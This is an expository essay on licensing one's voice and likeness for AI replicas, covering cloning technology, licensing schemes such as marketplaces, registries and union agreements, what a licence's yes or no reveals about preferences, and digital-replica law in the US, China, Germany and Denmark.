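# Licensing one's voice and likeness to AI systems, and what it shows about eliciting preferences

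## Likeness, digital replicas and the licences that cover them

Likeness licensing means giving someone else permission, usually for money, to make and use a computer-generated copy of one's face, body or voice. A person's likeness is the features by which others recognise them, chiefly face, body, voice and manner of moving. Actors and athletes were selling advertisers the use of their likeness long before computers could imitate anyone, but generative AI, software that produces new images, sound or video on request, has changed what they are selling. An advertiser who licenses an AI copy instead of a single photograph can have the actor appear to speak lines she never spoke, in languages she does not know, without calling her back to the studio.

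Ordinary people, as well as celebrities, now license their faces through apps and websites, some for a few dollars a use. These schemes also interest people who study how AI developers might find out what the public wants, because each involves asking a particular person a question about the use of AI and recording the answer.

### Replicas and synthetic performers

A digital replica is a realistic computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, and a voice clone is a replica of the voice alone. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) uses "digital replica" for any image, video or audio recording that realistically but falsely depicts someone, whether or not the person agreed and whatever digital tool produced it. Because this includes authorised replicas, "falsely" has to mean only that the depicted event never took place.

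The term "digital replica" covers both authorised and fraudulent uses. The country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke, used AI to release his first song in over a decade. Fraudsters used replicas of the head and staff of a multinational firm to steal $25.6 million. The technology in the two cases is much the same, but Travis agreed to the use of his voice and the people at the firm did not agree to the use of their likenesses. In a 2023 count cited by the US Copyright Office, 98% of all deepfake videos online were sexually explicit, and 99% of the people shown were women. The typical person shown in a replica was probably never asked for a licence.

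A synthetic performer, by contrast, is a realistic computer-made human who is not recognisable as any real person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, gives its members a test in *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024). If a live performer voices the character, it is not a synthetic performer. If the producer made the character to resemble an actual performer, it is a digital replica and the replica rules apply. In an awkward intermediate case, a producer types an actor's name into an image generator and asks for, say, his nose. The producer needs his consent if the nose is recognisably his.

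New York's advertising law also depends on whether viewers could recognise a real person, as Ren notes in *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026). But recognition comes in degrees, and digital replicas and synthetic performers can do much the same work on screen. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, acknowledged in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the two differ very little in capability. He said the main difference is that a replica has a performer behind it who must consent and get paid. With a synthetic performer, there is no obvious person to ask for consent, though somebody may still lose a role to it.

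### How people make a replica

Most of the work of cloning a voice happens before the person being cloned is involved. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba first trained a general speech model on more than five million hours of recordings in ten languages. A component called a tokenizer cuts sound into short slices and replaces each slice with codes from a fixed list. This turns speech into a sequence the model can learn to continue, much as a language model continues text.

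To clone a voice, a user supplies about three seconds of recorded speech. An encoder reduces the clip to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. The model generates codes that fit both the embedding and the text the user has typed, and a final component turns the codes into audio. If the user also has a transcript of the clip, the model can use the clip and transcript together as an example to continue from, which keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

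The Qwen Team released these models under a licence that lets anyone download and reuse them. Someone with a laptop and a voicemail message can therefore clone the speaker's voice without any company's help and without the speaker knowing.

Video replicas also need little source material. *MegaAvatar* (2026) is a system that turns one photograph and an audio clip into a video of the person talking. It predicts from the audio how a three-dimensional model of the body would move, then uses that prediction to guide the video. But a single photograph shows only one angle and one expression, so the software must invent everything else.

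HeyGen, a company that sells videos of this kind, describes in *Avatar V* (2026) a model that works from a video of the person lasting anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. The model can draw on the whole clip as it generates each frame, whereas earlier systems compressed the person into a small fixed summary. This lets it reproduce the person's talking rhythm, habitual expressions and gestures as well as their looks. As little as ten seconds of the clip's audio is enough to reproduce the voice. HeyGen already uses the system commercially and has served millions of requests with it. *Identity as Presence* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Peking University, puts several people into one generated scene, each with the right face and voice.

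In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested voice clones of 100 public figures, made from excerpts of their interviews and podcasts. They asked 1,290 listeners to judge whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two different real recordings of one speaker and 26% for real recordings of two different people. In most trials the listener could not name the speaker, so the figures are a weak guide to how a friend or a fan would hear the clone.

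Clones did better in other experiments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites work by Barrington and colleagues in which participants matched clones to the real speaker about 80% of the time, but correctly told AI voices from human ones only about 60% of the time. These results measure different things, since a clone may sound human without sounding like a particular person. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones across 16 scam-call excerpts, often mistaking the human recordings for artificial ones.

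Most people with a social media account have already published enough material for someone to copy them, so a licence seldom provides access to something otherwise unavailable. Instead, the person uses it to specify which copies they accept, and relies on law, contract or a company's goodwill to stop the rest.

### Licences, consent and asking people what they want

A *licence* is permission, on stated terms, to do something that the holder of a right could otherwise forbid. The holder keeps the right. A narrator grants a licence when she lets a publisher use a clone of her voice for one audiobook, for one year. If she sold the right itself, that would be an assignment. The U.S. Copyright Office advised Congress to allow licensing of replica rights but not outright assignment.

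In the experiments, Ren wrote licences as short records covering six cases. Permission may be in force for the purpose in question, or only for another purpose. The person may have refused, or agreed and later withdrawn. There may be no record, or only the requester's word that the person said yes. The last five cases all amount to "no valid licence", but they reflect quite different states of mind, and when there is no record, nobody knows the person's state of mind.

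*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) takes consent to mean agreement that is freely given and informed. An actor consents in this sense if she understands what the studio will do with a scan of her body and agrees to it, and could have refused without losing the part. An extra who hurriedly signs the same form because the queue is moving has granted a licence, perhaps a binding one, but has hardly consented.

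Under *opt-in*, nobody may use a person's likeness until that person agrees. For example, an app leaves your face out of other users' videos unless you switch the feature on. Under *opt-out*, others may use the likeness until the person objects. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that an opt-out rule in practice opts everyone in, because no artist can find and notify every AI developer. They also point out that a person can agree to some uses and not others. A singer might let fans generate songs in her voice but object to a company training its next model on her recordings, or to a particular platform distributing the songs.

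A *stakeholder* is anyone affected by an AI system, whether or not anyone consulted them. A dubbing actor who loses work to the clone of a colleague's voice is a stakeholder in that clone, though the licence names only the colleague.

*Preference elicitation* means any method for finding out what people want. The Qwen Team built pairs of speech samples from human feedback and trained its model towards the samples people preferred. Kyi and colleagues held hour-long interviews with 20 creative professionals about what they wanted from the rules on AI. A licence offer can also elicit preferences, because whoever makes it proposes a use and perhaps a price, then sees whether the person accepts.

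### Six kinds of scheme

The schemes differ a good deal in who answers and in how much they get to say.

| Scheme | Who answers | The question | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contract | One person, often through an agent | May this company make and use a replica of you, for this purpose and fee? | The two parties, in private |
| Marketplace | Anyone who uploads photos or recordings | What is your price, which uses will you allow, and do you accept this buyer? | The marketplace company |
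| Platform feature | Users of one app | Who on this app may generate videos with your likeness? | The platform company |
| Public registry | Anyone who signs up | Is AI use of your likeness allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited? | The registry, in a form that AI systems can query |
| Union agreement | Negotiators and voting members, then each performer | Are these minimum terms acceptable? Then: may we replicate you for this production? | Union and employers keep the agreement; the employer keeps each consent |
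| Data cooperative | Members, directly or through people they elect | Who may use our pooled data, and on what terms? | The cooperative |

Marketplaces ask ordinary people the most detailed questions about licensing their likeness. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) describes Chinese face-licensing platforms where users prove their identity, upload photographs and set a price per use. Some platforms also ask which roles they will allow, such as villains, romances or death scenes. When a buyer picks a face, its owner has 24 hours to accept, and the platform keeps about 30%.

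The registry that the Human Consent Foundation describes in *Protect Human Creativity* stores people's choices for AI companies to look up. It does not make deals, and the foundation says explicitly that it is not a licensing organisation.

Under the union agreement, a studio owns the replica it makes of an actor during a film job, but cannot use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment (SAG-AFTRA, *A.I. Principal Basics*, 2024). Data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together who may use it, developed around things like health records and driving logs rather than faces. The table includes them because they also depend on permission, which their members decide on collectively.

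### From 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 a song called "Heart on My Sleeve" drew over fifteen million views on social media with unauthorised AI replicas of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Later that month the Canadian musician Grimes publicly offered her voice to anyone who wanted to make songs with AI, in exchange for half the royalties on any that succeeded. Few performers had tried anything like this open offer with a price fixed in advance.

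That summer SAG-AFTRA's members went on strike against the film and television studios for almost four months. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations* lists AI among the main issues. The contract took effect on 9 November 2023, the day the strike ended. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*, it requires a studio that uses an actor's replica to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked, at the actor's daily rate or the minimum rate, whichever is higher.

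Likeness permissions reached consumers in September 2025 with OpenAI's video app Sora, which let users record themselves once and choose who else could put them in videos. Face-licensing marketplaces spread in China from about May 2026. Potential demand there was high, as more than 90% of the 430,000 ultrashort dramas released in the first eight months of the year were AI-generated. In June 2026 the actor Cate Blanchett launched the Human Consent Registry at the European Parliament. It was the first public product of RSL Media (now the Human Consent Foundation), a nonprofit she had co-founded earlier that year. Registration is free for individuals, but The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) points out that the registry cannot compel any AI company to honour an entry. Also that June, SAG-AFTRA's members approved a new contract, and a US Senate committee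 unanimously advanced a bill to give everyone a federal right over replicas of themselves.

### What the asking might find out

AI developers decide whose faces a system will generate, which voices it will imitate and what it will refuse to do, and these decisions affect people who have no part in making them. A developer who wants to respect those people's wishes first has to learn what they are. Surveys and interviews are one way, and licensing is another. Licensing already happens on a large scale, with companies asking affected people one at a time about real uses, with money or reputation at stake. How much do companies learn about people's wishes this way?

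Wang Jinlin, a model from Guilin, licensed her face on ActID, a Chinese marketplace, in May 2026. By October no studio had asked to use it. ActID's database lists her as offering her face for sale, but she told Sixth Tone that she saw joining as a way to protect her portrait, because a stored record should flag unauthorised copies and oblige others to apply for permission.

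## What a yes or a no shows about a person's preferences

Someone who counted entries like Wang Jinlin's on ActID to find out how many people want AI copies of themselves would probably miscount her, because people can consent to something without wanting it.

### Consent and preference

Consent is an act that changes what other people may do. In her 1996 essay *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd observed that it can turn a trespasser into a dinner guest. Similarly, a publisher that releases an audiobook in a narrator's cloned voice without asking wrongs her, but releasing the same recording after she signs a licence does her no wrong.

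A preference is a ranking of outcomes. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) represents it as a set of comparisons between pairs of options, where a person either prefers one of the two or is undecided. The narrator might rank a clone plus $5,000 above no clone and no money, and rank both above a clone that earns her nothing. She can have this ranking before anyone asks her, and having it doesn't give anyone permission to do anything.

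Hurd thinks consent is a state of mind, while other philosophers think a person must communicate it. This dispute has limited bearing on licensing, because even on Hurd's view the state of mind is an intention to let the other person act, and people often intend things they wish they did not have to do.

A person can consent to a license without preferring it. Suppose an actor who is two months behind on her rent licenses her voice to a company she despises. She understands the terms and signs, and a court might well uphold the deal, but she would much rather have ordinary work and no clone of her voice.

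Preference without consent is probably more common than consent without preference, because most people have never been asked. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) includes survey answers from 252 artists on what compensation they would consider fair when AI models draw on their work, and 50 of them (19.8%) said they would donate their work freely. A company that trained on one of these artists' pictures without asking would be doing something the artist was happy with, but it would still lack the artist's consent.

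A developer needs people's consent to act permissibly, and licensing records show directly whether they gave it. A developer who also wants to know what people would like has to infer this from the records, and economists have a simple model for that inference.

### Reservation prices

Let *t* stand for a particular use of someone's likeness, such as a clone of her voice in one navigation app for two years. Her reservation price, *r(t)*, is the lowest payment at which she would accept that use. If a company offers her a price *p*, she accepts when *p* is at least *r(t)* and otherwise refuses. Her reservation price is zero if she would donate the use, negative if she would even pay to see it happen, and infinite if she would refuse any sum.

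One offer therefore yields one bit of information. A yes to $2,000 shows that her reservation price is $2,000 or less, and a no shows that it is more, but neither answer shows how far it is from $2,000.

In a hypothetical example, a company offers 1,000 voice actors $500 each for a one-year licence to clone their voices. It then raises the offer to $2,000, and finally to $10,000.

| Offer | Acceptances in total | New acceptances | Reservation prices of the new group | Total cost if everyone gets the same fee |
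|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 120 | 120 | $500 or less | $60,000 |
| $2,000 | 300 | 180 | Above $500, up to $2,000 | $600,000 |
| $10,000 | 450 | 150 | Above $2,000, up to $10,000 | $4,500,000 |
| (still refusing) | | 550 | Above $10,000, or no price at all | |

If the company had offered only $2,000, 300 people would have accepted and 700 would have refused. It would not have learned that 120 of the 300 would have signed for $500. It also could not have distinguished the 150 refusers who would have accepted a higher offer from the 550 who would turn down even $10,000. The claim that 70% of voice actors object to cloning would be false for at least 150 people.

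The company might still have stopped at $2,000. If it must pay everyone the same fee, the last step costs an extra $3.9 million for 150 more voices, or $26,000 each. Companies make offers to buy things, and they stop when buying is no longer worthwhile, possibly long before they have learned much about the people who refuse.

The example assumes that the actors treat each offer as the last. Real actors who suspected the price would rise would refuse $500 and wait. A researcher could avoid this by splitting the 1,000 actors at random into three groups and making each group a single offer at a different price. About 12%, 30% and 45% of the actors in the respective groups should accept. The researcher would then know roughly how reservation prices are spread across the population, but much less about any one person.

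Reservation prices also depend on how much people need money. A newcomer who signs for $500 may dislike the clone more than a well-paid star who refuses $10,000.

The remaining 550 people are the hardest to interpret. Some would sign for $12,000 and others would not sign for a million, but this data doesn't distinguish between them. Terms other than money might also change their answers. In the survey of artists, the largest group, 22.2%, wanted no payment but also no for-profit use. Their reservation price is zero for one kind of use and perhaps infinite for the other. About a quarter wanted some form of revenue share, and 9.9% rejected every option on the list. Only 8.7% chose a flat fee, the only thing the invented company offered.

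*Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) reports on a survey of queer and disabled fiction writers, who all agreed that nobody should train AI on copyrighted work without consent and pay. Yet the researchers suspect that most of these writers would turn down an opt-in scheme even for a considerable fee. Some despise machine writing as soulless, and some object to disinformation or environmental harm. Others refuse any involvement with AI as a tactic, hoping to protect their trade. That last group's preference is about what writers do together, so an offer to one writer cannot satisfy it.

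### Procedures that reward honest answers

Letting people name their own price, as the Chinese face-licensing marketplaces already do, does not reveal the least they would accept. A seller who receives whatever she asks for has good reason to ask for more than that, so her asking price overstates her reservation price by an unknown amount.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure, published in 1964, removes that reason. Suppose a voice actor's true reservation price for some use is $2,000.

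1. She states the lowest price she would accept.
2. A computer draws a price at random, say between $0 and $10,000.
3. If the drawn price is at least what she stated, she sells, and she receives the drawn price.
4. If the drawn price is lower, there is no deal.

Her statement affects whether she sells but not the price she gets. If she overstates her value and writes $3,000, and the draw is $2,500, she misses a sale that would have left her $500 better off. If she understates it and writes $1,000, and the draw is $1,500, she has to sell for $500 less than the use is worth to her. Any draw that doesn't fall between her statement and her true value gives her the same result as telling the truth, so lying can never help her.

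She does not lose much by overstating her price, though. If she writes $3,000, she is worse off only when the draw falls between $2,000 and $3,000. That happens one time in ten and costs her $500 on average, so her expected loss is $50. Someone who has not quite understood the rules, or who feels that any negotiation should start high, may not notice a penalty that small.

Researchers who use BDM therefore take care to explain it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants in a buyers' version stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and sold access at its cost price to anyone whose bid was high enough. They told participants that the bid could not affect the price, gave worked examples, and checked understanding with two test questions. Even so, the method has a mixed record. *The qualitative accuracy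 of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites experiments in which it failed with inexperienced subjects.

The second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, uses the same idea with rivals in place of a random number. Usually, buyers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A studio buying a voice would run it in reverse. If three actors submit sealed asking prices of $3,000, $4,200 and $6,000, the studio hires the first and pays her $4,200. Suppose $3,000 is her true minimum. If she had asked for $4,000, she would have got the same job and fee. If she had asked for $4,500, she would have lost work that pays well above her minimum. If a rival had asked for $2,800, she could have beaten him only by agreeing to work for less than her minimum. So again she does best to ask for her true minimum.

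Licensing markets rarely use either procedure, mostly because buyers want something other than accurate prices. A studio that needs a particular actor cannot let the deal depend on a random number. The auction needs several sellers the buyer likes equally well, so it might work for the voice on a phone menu but not for the lead in a game. Answering honestly is also safe only in a one-off sale. Voice actors often work for the same clients repeatedly, and a client who has learned that an actor would accept $2,000 has little reason to offer $4,000 next time.

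The closest test is *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025), which used versions of BDM to ask people about selling copies of their data from X, formerly Twitter. The two experiments each had 1,250 American participants. Some were asked to donate the data, some to sell it to a single buyer, and some to sell it through a marketplace with many buyers. Participants found out only afterwards that nobody would take their data.

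In the first experiment 67% were willing to sell, and in the second 62%. Payment raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points over donation. About 64% of those in the marketplace groups named a price within the researchers' suggested range, which was under $2, whereas earlier studies had offered $5 to $10. People may set little value on these data, or they may have taken the suggested range as a hint about what to ask. Raising the range did not significantly change the prices people named, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But no draw exceeded $1.75, so someone whose real price was $5 had no reason to say $5 rather than $50.

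Those who refused had to pick their reasons from a list, and few of the common reasons concerned money. In the first experiment, 60% wanted to know who would use the data, 58% wanted to understand the purpose, and 45% were unsure what the data contained. With better information, many of them might accept the same price, or refuse more firmly.

BDM rewards people for reporting what they now believe a thing is worth to them, but it may not reward them enough to find out whether they are right. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) proves that BDM can miss people's informed values when learning takes effort. For example, an actor who has never heard a clone of her voice can give an honest price that she would change after listening to one for ten minutes.

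### What people say and what they accept

Economists call the preferences people report in surveys *stated* preferences, and those inferred from choices that require giving something up *revealed* preferences. The usual advice is to trust the choices. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) gives the standard argument that surveys measure attitudes well but predict behaviour badly, because people give up nothing by ticking a box.

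The US National Association of Voice Actors runs the best-known surveys of voice actors. In its 2025 survey, 60% of participants said they would consider an AI copy of their voice if it was "created ethically" (NAVA, 2025). The association collected 1,305 responses over about two weeks that February, through social media, voice actors' Facebook groups and its own contact list. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply.

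The word "ethically" leaves each respondent free to imagine a deal she would like. In the model, a yes means that her reservation price is finite for at least one use *t*. If 60% said yes, at most about 40% of those who answered would reject cloning in every form. That figure would not show whether anyone is offering the deals the 60% had in mind. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) also includes questions on whether respondents have agreed to a clone made by someone else and how much it earned them in 2025, which come nearer to revealed preference.

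Variety's research arm and the polling firm HarrisX surveyed 308 media and entertainment workers and 1,001 US consumers for a 2024 study. *How Gen AI Will Change 16 Film & Tv Production Jobs* (Schomer, 2024) reported that strong majorities of both groups thought permission should be required for AI training and for replicas of a person's style or likeness. This is a preference about the rules, and a worker who holds it may intend to say yes when asked or may want the chance to say no. An actor's answer to a licence offer wouldn't reveal this preference, because the offer is already a request for permission.

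The case for trusting choices over surveys is weaker here than in a supermarket. Alizadeh and Gilardi describe a "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about their data and then share them anyway. This is usually taken to mean that they do not worry much, but the Annenberg School's *Americans Can't Consent* (2023) supports a different reading. Its nationally representative survey of 2,014 US adults found people who reject the idea that they are trading data for benefits, and who despair of controlling what companies do. Someone who has given up will click "accept" just as quickly as someone who does not mind, so telling them apart requires asking them, which means relying on stated preferences again.

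### From "they opted in" to "they want this"

A company that cites thousands of opt-ins as proof that people want its product is assuming that those people knew what they were agreeing to, agreed freely, had real alternatives, and have not changed their minds. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the company has a signed agreement.

**Informed.** For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 American voice actors with 4 to 20 years' experience. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered how the actors find work, audition, sign contracts and send files. Interviews with 20 people recruited by email can show how a problem comes about, but not how common it is.

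One actor was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. He signed a contract without a lawyer that covered "any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company had rented his voice to other firms. It appeared in commercials, explainer videos and a video game, and he received no extra pay. Another actor described an audiobook contract with an attachment, "Exhibit A", that contained a clause allowing voice replication. The publisher signs the attachment, and the actor never saw it. Other participants heard their audition recordings in finished productions that had never hired them.

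People can consent without understanding everything they sign, as patients do when they agree to operations they could not describe. They need to grasp the main points, and contracts can make that easier. The 2023 film and television contract requires a producer to give a reasonably specific description of how it will use a replica. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024), the consent clause must also stand out from the rest of the contract, and the performer must sign or initial it separately. An actor can picture her replica in one described scene, so her yes is decent evidence of what she wants for that scene. A yes to use in a technology "now unknown" is evidence of very little, because nobody can picture what they are agreeing to.

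**Free.** In the same bulletin, the union tells members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not agree to a digital replica. Producers could always turn people down for any lawful reason, and they were already making scans a condition of the job, though less openly. The contract added a notice requirement, so that performers know about the condition before they take the part.

Suppose a part is worth $30,000 more to an actor than her best alternative, and her reservation price for a scan, the least she would accept for it on its own, is $8,000. The producer offers her the part on the condition that she is scanned, with no extra pay for the scan. She signs because $30,000 is more than $8,000. Her yes shows only that her reservation price for the scan is below $30,000, not that she does not mind being scanned.

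It can reasonably be argued that she is still free. On an account that goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves you worse off than you would normally have been, and an offer if it does not. The producer never owed her the part, and if she refuses, she is where she would have been had he never called, so he has made her an offer. That seems right about whether her yes counts as permission, though courts have their own tests. But a fair offer can still bundle two things so tightly that her answer shows little about her preference for either.

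The union's better reply is that the contract partly separates getting the job from agreeing to how the replica is used. With limited exceptions, a producer must describe each new use of the replica and get the actor's consent to it. An actor who accepted the scan to get the job can therefore refuse a particular use later, when she already has the part. She may still feel some pressure to agree because she is worried about the next job. But her yes to a described use during production is much better evidence of what she wants than her yes to a scan when she was being hired.

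**Real alternatives.** Someone can be under no pressure from the buyer and still have only bad options. A few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, so an actor may believe that if she refuses a paid clone, her voice will be cloned without pay. Her yes then shows that she prefers being paid. Hutiri and colleagues point out that many creators do not trust companies to respect a refusal, and this distrust gives them less reason to refuse.

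Some people have alternatives and use them. Sharma and colleagues interviewed an actor whose agent asked a client to confirm that it would not use a recording for AI. The client would not confirm anything, so the actor and agent turned the work down. Few of the other participants had an agent. A yes is better evidence of what a person wants if they could afford to refuse, but the signed form does not usually record whether they could.

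A form with only two boxes also hides who is undecided. McElfresh and colleagues gave people 15 hypothetical pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. A group of 60 had to choose. A second group of 62 could also opt to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers, about 30%. When the second group did choose, they picked the more popular patient 89% of the time, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose. Forced choices therefore differed both from the choices people made when they could flip a coin and from an even split of the undecided answers, which would have given the more popular patient only 77%. A licensing form that offers only "accept" and "decline" turns undecided people into yeses and noes in a similarly unpredictable way.

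People always choose from limited options, and their choices still rank those options. An actor's yes or no therefore shows whether they prefer the company's deal to no deal, but not whether they would rather AI cloning did not exist, because that was not an option. Adding options such as "not now" or "only for this purpose" recovers some of the information that a yes-or-no form loses.

A person's yes or no may not be stable. The man behind the voice assistant regrets agreeing to his original deal, which he said locked him into a much lower rate than the assistant's female voice, who reportedly earns about $250,000 a year. NAVA's 2026 survey included a comment from people who are not fully on board with AI but may reconsider.

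The market for voice acting has been changing quickly enough to give actors second thoughts about a licensing decision. In the 2025 survey, nearly 15% of voice actors said they had lost work to synthetic voices. In the 2026 survey, which drew 1,379 responses, the figure was 21%, according to NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), whose headline still gives the 2025 figure. Different people answered each time, so part of the rise may come from who replied. But an actor who licensed her voice in early 2025 based her decision on a market that had changed noticeably a year later.

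The objection is weaker than it seems, because people can regret decisions they wanted to make at the time, and contracts are useful because they hold when people change their minds. The man may well have wanted the deal on the day he signed, as far as he understood it. His yes is evidence about that day, and it becomes weaker evidence of what he wants the longer the company relies on it. A company with a one-year licence has to ask again to keep using the voice, while one with a perpetual licence can use it for decades without finding out whether his answer has changed.

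## What the law requires before consent counts

The man who licensed his voice "in perpetuity" signed an ordinary contract, and at the time American law put few limits on how vague or long such a contract could be. Since 2024 legislators have begun to set limits for digital replicas, under which a licence can fail, in whole or in part, if the company asked for it in the wrong way. Each rule reflects a judgment about when a signature is poor evidence of what the signer wanted. These rules matter only where the person has a legal right to forbid the use, because otherwise the company doesn't need a licence.

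### Property and dignity

A personality right is a legal right to control the use of one's name, image or voice. American law mostly treats it as a commercial asset, while much of Europe and Asia treats it as part of a person's dignity.

The American version grew out of privacy law. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose face a flour company had printed on about 25,000 posters without asking her. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the state legislature made it unlawful to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The law let people forbid these uses, but it did not clearly give them a right they could sell. It now covers voices too.

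Haelan Laboratories, a chewing gum company, had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs, but its rival Topps signed some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, and that this promise had no effect on anyone else. In the 1953 Haelan case, a federal appeals court held that a player also had a "right of publicity", a right in the commercial value of his picture, which he could grant exclusively to one company. Haelan could therefore enforce its licence against Topps. Most US states now recognise some form of this right.

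*Midler v. Ford* (1988) extended the idea to imitation. Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial, and she declined. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like her as possible. It had permission to use the song and did not use Midler's own voice, but the court held that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product was unlawful in California. The ruling gave Midler's refusal legal force, but it did not protect a dubbing actor whom the public could not name.

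German courts derive a general right of personality from the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, and a 1907 statute forbids publishing people's pictures without their consent. People can license their image but can withdraw consent for a serious reason, such as a deep change of conviction. The same statute presumes, in cases of doubt, that someone who was paid to pose consented to publication.

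China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies to the people who list their faces on marketplaces like ActID. It bars them from giving up or transferring personality rights, though they may license a name or portrait. Courts must read an unclear portrait licence in the person's favour. If the licence has no clear end date, either side can end it at any time with reasonable notice. The person can end even a fixed-term licence early for good reason, but may owe compensation.

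The code extends its protection of portraits to voices, and in 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied it to a voice actor surnamed Yin. A company that had recorded Yin reading audiobooks passed the recordings to a software firm, and they were used to make a text-to-speech voice. The recording company owned the copyright and had given permission, but the court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to clone the voice in it. It awarded Yin 250,000 yuan (about $35,000).

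Denmark's government drew on copyright law instead. The bill it published in mid-2025 amended the Copyright Act so that anyone could object to realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice shared without consent. It made exceptions for parody and satire, extended protection to 50 years after death, and was due to take effect on 31 March 2026.

### The rules for a valid licence

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, would create a federal right over replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version on 18 June 2026. On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up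 the companion bill by late June, according to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). The federal rules are therefore still proposals, but California's AB 2602 and a very similar New York statute have applied to contracts for personal or professional services, such as acting, since 1 January 2025.

The federal bill's first condition is a signed, written licence, which guards against false claims of consent and disputes over what was agreed. The version introduced in May let an "authorized representative" sign for a living adult. The committee removed that option, so an adult would now have to sign personally. This matters because an agent who earns commission on a deal may want it more than the client does.

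The licence must also contain "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A clause allowing a narrator's clone to read one publisher's gardening books in English and Spanish would presumably meet this requirement, while one covering "promotional and other purposes" presumably would not. Courts will have to decide the many cases in between.

The ten-year limit protects people who change their minds. A licence from a living person would be valid "only to the extent" that it lasts no more than ten years, so a perpetual licence would probably shrink to ten years rather than fail altogether. Ten years is still a long time for a voice actor, whose prospects can change noticeably in one. Unlike the Chinese code, the bill has no provision for leaving early. It also lets a company keep using works made under the licence after the licence ends. A publisher could make an audiobook in the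 ninth year and sell it for decades, though it could not use the clone to make another one after the licence expired.

Children get stronger protection. A licence for someone under 18 could last at most five years, would end on their eighteenth birthday, and, unlike an adult's, would need a court's approval. The judge guards against pressure as well as immaturity, since a child's parents may want the money and the child may say yes to please them.

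After a death, the right passes to heirs or whoever the person named in a will. It lasts ten years and can be renewed for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, as long as the holder shows that public use continues. A licence from the heirs needs a signed document, which is evidence of their wishes and not the dead person's. Unlike a living person, the heirs can also sell the right outright.

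The bill does not require anyone to get legal advice. California and New York address advice indirectly, through laws on contract clauses that let a company use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person. For new performances, such a clause is unenforceable only if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica terms nor a union agreement that covers replicas.

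| Description of the uses | Lawyer or union agreement? | Can the company enforce the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes | Yes |
| Specific | No | Yes |
| Vague | Yes | Yes |
| Vague | No | Generally no |

The lawyer is therefore a substitute for a clear description. This makes sense as a way to stop companies taking advantage of people, since a lawyer can warn a client what a vague clause might permit, but less sense as a way to learn what people want. An actor who signs a vague clause on good advice has knowingly accepted a risk, but her signature doesn't show which uses she would welcome.

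Under a further exception in California's law, a vague clause is still enforceable if the replica's uses fit the terms of the original job and the fundamental character of what the performer recorded. This lets a studio fix a line of dialogue without a new negotiation.

None of these laws does much about pressure on adults, and a producer can still make a scan a condition of the job. The federal bill exempts licences under union agreements that address replicas, so the protection of members under those agreements depends on what their union negotiated. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does more about pressure. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether a company made a contract depend on consent to data use that the contract did not need. The regulation also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. But companies can process personal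 data on other grounds, including the need to perform a contract, so a studio may not have to rely on consent.

The federal bill would not cover conduct under a licence signed before it became law, so it would not help the man behind the voice assistant. The California and New York laws depend on when a company makes the new performance, so they can apply to a clause signed years earlier.

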